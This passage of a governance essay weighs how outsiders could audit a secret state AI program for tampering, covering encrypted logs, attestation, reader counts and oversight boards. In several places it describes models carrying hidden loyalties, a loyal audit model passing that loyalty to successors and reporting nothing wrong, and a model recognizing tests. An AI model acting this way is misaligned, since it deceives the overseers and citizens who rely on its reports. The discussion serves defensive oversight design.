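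The head could also destroy the log, and the court could not recover it from the hashes. Someone outside the program could therefore store an encrypted copy, with the key split among five people so that any three could open it. A spy who recruited one of the five would get nothing readable. The copy should contain the training data, code and approvals, but only hashes of the checkpoints, so that the weights cannot be stolen from it.

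### A controller who owns the hardware

Enclaves were designed mainly to protect a customer from the company whose computers it rents. But a state that attests to its own model possesses the machine, may employ people who can attack chips physically, and might be able to pressure the manufacturer for a signing key. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit separately on hardware from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. However, the weights could leak if any one of these systems failed.

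Cankaya and colleagues propose a design that requires no processor that both sides trust. A device hashes all the data entering or leaving a data center, and the operator keeps the original data. Simple optical splitters let each side check the signals with its own equipment. The verifier receives only hashes but can later demand that the operator send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the verifier. Cankaya and colleagues have only described a design, but they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

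Monitoring the cables into a data center was intended for international agreements, but it could also help an inspector check whether a domestic program's log includes every file that came in from outside. It would miss altered examples that someone wrote on a computer inside the data center, because those would never cross the monitored cables. To catch them, the inspector would need more equipment between the machines, and a security officer might reasonably worry about letting in any device that the program did not build.

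Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the problem of hardware ownership because inspectors can verify them on an independent computer. Repeating the training exactly also avoids it, if inspectors can use their own machine. With either method, inspectors still need evidence that the committed model is the one analysts are using.

### Audit tools that the program supplies

Auditors would need AI to read large amounts of training data, and the program under audit might have the only models cleared to see it. If one of those models already served the head, it could make the next model loyal too, as in Forethought's story of Project Prometheus, and then report that nothing was wrong.

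Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a similar problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He explained how someone could alter a compiler, the software that turns source code into a working program, so that it inserted a backdoor into a login program and copied the alteration into new versions of itself. A person who read the source code of the compiler or the login program would find nothing wrong.

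AI models can pass on traits in an equally hidden way. Banerjee and Aarne describe research in which one model learned a trait from harmless-looking data written by another. This works only if both come from the same original model, which would often be true of successive versions in one program. Auditors should therefore avoid using a model to check training examples written by a closely related one.

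The auditors could record the hash of another developer's model, bring the model into the secure facility, and leave it there when they finished. They could also test the program's own tool by planting examples that favor the head and checking whether the tool reports them. But a loyal model might recognize the test, so an independent model would be safer for simple searches, even if it were a year or two behind.

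## Who should be let in, and how many?

A complete log of a model's training is useful only if someone outside the controllers' command reads it. But a foreign service could recruit any reader, and controllers with something to hide will prefer readers who cause no trouble. Any plan for granting access therefore has to withstand both a leak to a foreign state and capture by the officials it is meant to check.

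### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that each reader has a 0.1 percent chance per year of leaking the program's secrets to a foreign state, and a 20 percent chance of noticing that someone has tampered with the model. Suppose also that the readers act independently. With n readers, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

and the chance that all of them miss the tampering is

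0.8ⁿ.

| Readers | Chance of a leak in a year | Chance that all miss the tampering, if they are independent | The same chance, if the controllers choose every reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 33% | 66% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.2% | 51% |
| 100 | 9.5% | Almost zero | 50% |

If the readers are independent, increasing their number from 5 to 20 adds 1.5 percentage points of leak risk and makes it far less likely that all of them miss the change. Increasing it further to 100 adds another 7.5 points and makes detection almost no more likely.

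The best number of readers also depends on how likely tampering is. If a leak and an undetected change would do equal harm, the expected harm is lowest with 14 readers when the chance of tampering in a given year is 10 percent, and with 4 when it is 1 percent. Nobody knows the real chance, and it probably depends on the readers, because a leader who expects to be caught may not try.

The last column drops the assumption of independence. It supposes a 50 percent chance that the controllers have managed to pick only people who will never report them, which makes the chance of a miss

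0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ.

If the controllers pick all the readers, the chance that every reader misses the change never falls below 50 percent, however many they add, while the leak risk keeps rising. With 20 readers, the chance that all of them miss it is 51 percent. If someone else picks 5 of the 20, that chance falls to 17 percent, and the leak risk stays at 2 percent, provided those 5 are as trustworthy as the rest.

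The 20 percent figure also depends on the readers understanding training data. If 20 legislators each had a 1 percent chance of spotting the change, all of them would miss it 82 percent of the time.

Not every reader needs access to everything. Someone can find an unapproved training run by reading the logs, without access to the weights. If only 4 of the 20 readers enter the room where the weights are, the yearly chance that a reader helps to steal them is 0.4 percent. The other 16 could still tell a foreign service how the program trains its models, which would be a serious loss, but the service wouldn't get a working copy.

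### Forethought's minimum list

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought says that AI projects should ideally publish what their models can do, who uses them and with how much computing power, how they are meant to behave, and what safeguards exist. This covers models that only the project's own staff use. Where publication would endanger national security, help people misuse the models or give away trade secrets, Forethought still wants the project to inform several groups:

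- a significant number of its own employees
- officials in the executive branch
- legislators, including several from each major party
- expert bodies, such as AI safety institutes and independent auditing organizations.

It would add academics, allied countries, civil society groups and journalists where possible.

A spy who recruited one of these legislators would get descriptions but not the model's weights. The descriptions could still do damage, since a list of what an intelligence agency uses its model for would show a rival what the agency is working on.

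Capture is the bigger problem, because the controllers hire and promote the employees, and some executive officials may themselves be controllers. Legislators from the opposing party are much harder to capture, but few of them could recognize a poisoned training set. Forethought therefore wants auditors to have enough access to verify that the shared information is accurate and that the project had good reason for anything it removed. Legislators who cannot examine a model themselves could then rely on the auditors. This arrangement depends heavily on who appoints the auditors and whether the project can refuse to renew their contract.

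Forethought also thinks auditors and employees from several teams should have AI research tools as powerful as those the project's leaders have. Otherwise the leaders could use better tools to give a model a loyalty that nobody else can find. In a classified program, this would mean letting the auditors use the most capable secret model inside the building.

Forethought also suggests that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup, but this fits a classified program badly. On an isolated network, the alert would need an outside connection, and a security officer would have good reason to object to a model that can send messages from a sealed building. The alert could instead go to someone inside, if the head of the program couldn't choose that person, but a model that already served the head might never send the alert.

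### One project or several?

A government could also keep rival developers in business, so that no single group decides who gets to examine the best models. With only one project, its models would lose independent checks. Forethought points out that the project would also have no competitors for customers, and so less reason to let anyone else use its best systems. Every ministry and military unit would depend on the same supplier, so a secret loyalty in its models would extend to everything the government runs on them.

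The main argument for centralizing is security. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar accept that one project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have a larger budget and probably the government's best protection. But they expect a single project to attract earlier and more determined attacks. It might also grow so large that it had more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. And the government could provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. They conclude that the overall effect on the risk of theft is unclear.

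They may overstate the case for several projects. A thief needs to break into only one project to steal a frontier model, so overall security is only as good as that of the worst-protected project. Each project also needs its own set of readers. At the invented leak rate above, three projects with 20 readers each would have a combined 5.8 percent chance of a leak per year, compared with 2 percent for one project.

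Centralization looks worse when the danger is tampering. Davidson and Hadshar think a single project could probably install a secret loyalty more easily, because fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose it. A government could write checks and balances into the project's rules. But a company with competitors keeps some good habits because it would lose business without them, while a single project would keep them only as a matter of policy. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop the project from ignoring that policy once it had enormous power.

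They conclude, in what they call a rough research note, that centralization is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, though they are very uncertain. They are more confident that a well-designed project of either kind would be much better than a badly designed one.

One design they mention would limit the central project to pre-training and safety testing, and give several private companies access to models close to its best, which they could fine-tune and sell. This would address tampering fairly well, since Davidson has said that post-training staff are best placed to insert a loyalty, and here competing companies would do the post-training. It would not remove a loyalty the central project had already inserted. Each company would also become another place to steal the weights from, unless it fine-tuned the models on the project's own machines.

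If a government centralizes anyway, Forethought prefers a partnership with companies to nationalization. It also wants authority divided so that no senior official can decide too much alone, and it wants legislative committees and courts to oversee the project.

### A board that can say no

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to describe how to make a single US government AGI project safer. She takes no position on whether the United States should build AGI this way.

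She would put a civilian-led board of technical experts at the top. Congress would give the board the legal power to approve or forbid training a much larger model or using a new model for research inside the project. Before each major stage, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it is safe to go on, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. The board could also require the technical teams to report to it.

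She suggests modeling its appointments on those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates up to five experts to that board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Energy Department must let the safety board into its facilities and respond to the board's recommendations but may reject them, whereas the AGI board's decisions would be binding.

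Five members and a small staff would add little to the risk of a leak. The limit on party membership makes the board harder to capture, though less than it seems to, because the president chooses all five members and could fill the last two seats with political independents who owe him their careers. The board would be harder to capture if the leaders of the other party chose those two members.

Below the board, Hastings-Woodhouse wants two teams. An internal audit team would check that staff follow the safety rules and look for weaknesses in the rules. She doubts that existing inspectors general have the expertise for this and suggests a special inspector general for the project, like those Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue. A risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage. She would keep this team separate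 from the people who decide which risks to accept, because they have an interest in a low estimate.

She wants her dissent channel to resolve complaints, not just pass them upward. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to do this when its staff disagree with a technical decision. A panel of three reviews the complaint, and ideally its members understand the subject and work outside the complainant's chain of command. In the AGI project, members of the audit team could sit on the panel. A surrogate could present the case to keep the complainant anonymous, and the complainant could appeal. Contractors could use the channel too. She warns that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using existing channels, and that nobody has yet tested whether whistleblower law protects those who do.

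The engineer in the invented program could ask a surrogate to report her suspicion about the long training run. She would be one of 56 people who might have noticed it. A complaint from one of the four people in the sub-compartment would be much less anonymous. If it described an altered example that only those four had seen, the head of the program would have a one-in-four chance of guessing who had complained, even if the complaint came through a surrogate.

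Hastings-Woodhouse's otherwise detailed design doesn't address need-to-know rules or compartments, and she places the concentration of power outside the scope of her report. The board would get the same access to data centers, information and staff as on-site contractors, but contractors in a classified program see only what their own tasks require. In the invented program, 56 of the 60 people in post-training cannot open the altered files, and a board with the same access as one of those 56 could not open them either. The statute would have to give the board and the audit team access to every compartment, including any that the project creates later.

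Her safety cases are also mainly about losing control of an AI system or someone misusing it to cause a disaster. A model that quietly slants summaries in favor of one official might pass every stage unless the board asked specifically about loyalties.

Hastings-Woodhouse would let even junior technical staff halt a training run immediately if they suspected an extreme danger. She recognizes that an insider could abuse this power to sabotage the project, so an unapproved pause would be short. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and finally from the board. The same rule could help someone who suspected tampering, because it would give investigators time to look before further training changed the weights.

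### Should anyone develop AGI in secret at all?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, would let in far more people. In the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that whoever first develops AGI will try to hide it for months. Only the leadership, the security staff and a few teams would know what the newest systems could do. A few dozen people would have to work out whether those systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to ignore.

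He doesn't expect the White House to correct this by inviting many experts, since each one is a possible leak. He also thinks that project leaders who wanted power for themselves would have good reason to tell the president about the project early and ask for help with security. If an employee later tried to expose them, the president's first thought would be that the employee was a traitor, so the fear of leaks would protect the project leaders.

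Kokotajlo used to believe openness would make the race to AGI more dangerous. He changed his mind partly because he now expects rivals to race as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. He also expects China's government to find out what is happening even if the American public doesn't, just as Soviet intelligence found out about the atomic bomb.

Kokotajlo proposes that once a company's systems reach certain scores, the company should publish the best results of all its internal models and let at least 10,000 outside researchers use those models under heavy monitoring. It would not have to release the weights. It would publish its safety case and let employees criticize it publicly without asking permission. Kokotajlo thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into examining the models and the arguments for their safety. He admits that bad actors would learn some things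 sooner, and that he is not confident in the details.

Critics have replied that American companies probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Published results could show competitors which research direction works and help them raise money, and competitors could train their own models on the answers. Others think people in the industry already know roughly what their rivals are doing, so publication would mostly inform everybody else. The two sides disagree mainly about how much publication would speed up competitors.

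His comparison with the atomic bomb only partly supports his conclusion. The Soviet Union learned the design because a few insiders gave it away, which shows that secrecy can fail but not that it gains nothing. Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. A government that can delay a rival by a year will want to, even if it expects the rival to learn everything eventually.

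Kokotajlo's plan would be very hard to subvert as a check on internal tampering, because no program head could choose or intimidate 10,000 outsiders. But the outsiders could only question the models, and auditors who did that in Lamerton and Roger's experiment found a narrow secret loyalty only when they already knew whom it served. Among thousands of outsiders, someone might guess the right name. A state also couldn't open every model to them, because a model trained on intercepted cables might repeat them to a patient questioner. The state could let outsiders test a version from before the model was trained on classified data, but that would miss any change made afterward.

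### Readers who can open every compartment

A less drastic step would keep the compartments but give a small standing group the legal right to enter all of them. Its members could read the training data, code, approvals and logs, but would have no means of changing a file and no vote on deploying a model. Without a vote, they would never have to defend a decision of their own. The two lawyers who challenged the Bush administration's surveillance program in 2003 also had no decision of their own to defend.

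Such a group would be an obvious target for a foreign service, but the government could reduce this danger by dividing the reading among its members. Suppose the group has 12 members and the program has 6 compartments. If all 12 read everything, the chance that they all miss a change is 7 percent on the earlier assumptions, but a single traitor could give away the whole program. If each member reads 2 compartments, a traitor could give away only a third of it, but each compartment would have only 4 readers, and the chance that they all miss a change would be 41 percent.

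Replacing members regularly would keep them from growing too friendly with the staff, but it would also increase the number of people who know the secrets. With 12 seats and four-year terms, 60 people would have served after 20 years, and the 48 former members would still remember how the program trained its models.

The group's access would mean little if the controllers could create a sub-compartment it didn't know about. The law could forbid this, and the computers could help enforce the ban by blocking training on any file whose compartment isn't in a register the group keeps. The head of the invented program could still restrict the altered data to four people but would have to register the restriction, and the group could then open the files. If the head objected that an agent's life was at stake, staff could remove names and places from the copy most readers see. One reader would compare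 that copy with the original to check that nothing else had been removed.

The head might respond by labeling the altered examples as ordinary data, but then the other 56 people in post-training could read them. The head could evade the group more effectively by training the model on computers outside the registered system, so the group would also need an account of what all the program's chips were doing. The register would be valuable to a spy as a map of the program, so it could list the compartments by number only and be kept on a computer with no outside connection.

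### Who picks the readers?

The illustration suggests that five readers picked by somebody else can be more useful than eighty picked by the controllers. In the United States, the two party leaders in each chamber of Congress could each name an equal share of the readers, choosing from a list of qualified people like the one the National Academy of Sciences keeps for the nuclear safety board. Rivalry between the parties would give the appointees a reason to look, and the list would make them more likely to understand what they saw.

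Rivals also have a reason to report tampering that didn't happen. An opposition appointee could do so a month before an election, and the public could not check the claim without seeing secret files. The group could let any reader open any file but require readers with different appointers to agree before it makes a formal finding. This would make false accusations harder, but it would also let a loyal minority block a true one. A judge with access to the files could settle such disputes.

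An appointee might also leak to the press, and a controller would surely cite that risk as a reason to keep rivals out. Telling a newspaper that a model favors the president is very different from giving the model's weights to a foreign state, though the same secrecy laws may punish both. None of this works where one party controls every institution, because nobody outside the leadership can appoint anyone.

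### Publishing what the model is supposed to do

Letting outsiders read the model's specification, the document that describes its intended behavior, reveals much less secret information than letting them read its training data. Forethought thinks users should always be able to see the specification of a model they rely on. For high-stakes military and research uses, it proposes showing the full text to several independent groups and publishing an edited version, along with evidence of how well the model follows the specification.

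A published specification would give testers and users something to compare a model with, though it can't prove that the model is honest. An analyst who noticed that summaries never criticized a certain official could check whether the model was supposed to do that. If the specification didn't mention this behavior, she would have evidence of a fault, and nobody could easily tell her that it was a classified requirement. If the specification openly favored the official, the favoritism would be public, and courts and voters could deal with it.

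The redacted part is the obvious place to hide something. Rules about which weapons questions the model must refuse may well need to stay secret, because they could show an attacker what to ask, but a spy would learn almost nothing from rules about whose orders take priority. A legislature could therefore require the government to publish every rule about whose interests the model serves, and have the readers confirm that the secret part contains no other rules of that kind.

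### An end date for secrecy

Secrecy about a program could also lapse after a fixed period unless someone outside it agreed to an extension. The executive order on classification already ends the secrecy of most historically valuable US records after 25 years. That is a long time for an AI model. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, a rival could match a four-year-old model with about one sixty-fourth of the computing power it originally took, and would have much less reason to steal the old one.

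Other secrets keep their value longer, since an agent named in the training data may still be alive in thirty years. The end dates should therefore differ. Approvals and specifications should open first, then code and weights, and intelligence sources last. Access could also widen in steps, for example from the standing readers to all members of the oversight committees after two years, and to the public much later.

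Opening the record to successors on a fixed date would not help people who are using an altered model now, but it could deter a leader from ordering a change, since the leader would know when successors, perhaps hostile ones, will read about it. This works only if the leader cannot destroy the record first or extend the secrecy alone. The rule would be easy to defeat if the president could keep postponing the date, as the president can with the limit on telling only the Gang of Eight about a covert action.

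### Inspectors from allied countries

Forethought would ideally have allied nations help oversee a centralized project. It mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a model for sharing decisions between countries. In it, the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without each other's consent.

No program head can appoint or dismiss a foreign government's inspector. An ally that uses the same model for its own defense also has a strong reason to find out whom the model serves. But the ally will care most about whether the model favors the United States over its allies, and may care much less about whether it favors the president over Congress. An ally that depends on American protection may also keep quiet about what it finds. Allied agencies can even share an interest in the deception, as the CIA and the BND did for more than two decades at Crypto AG.

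The other danger is a leak. A country that admits an allied inspector is exposed to the weaknesses of the ally's vetting, as the Americans were when they relied on the British clearance of Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy. Each additional ally adds another vetting system that a foreign service could try to defeat.

Allied inspectors could do useful work with less access. They could confirm that the model their own government uses is the one that passed the tests, and they could read its approval log inside an American facility. Neither task would require the model's weights or the names of any country's agents.
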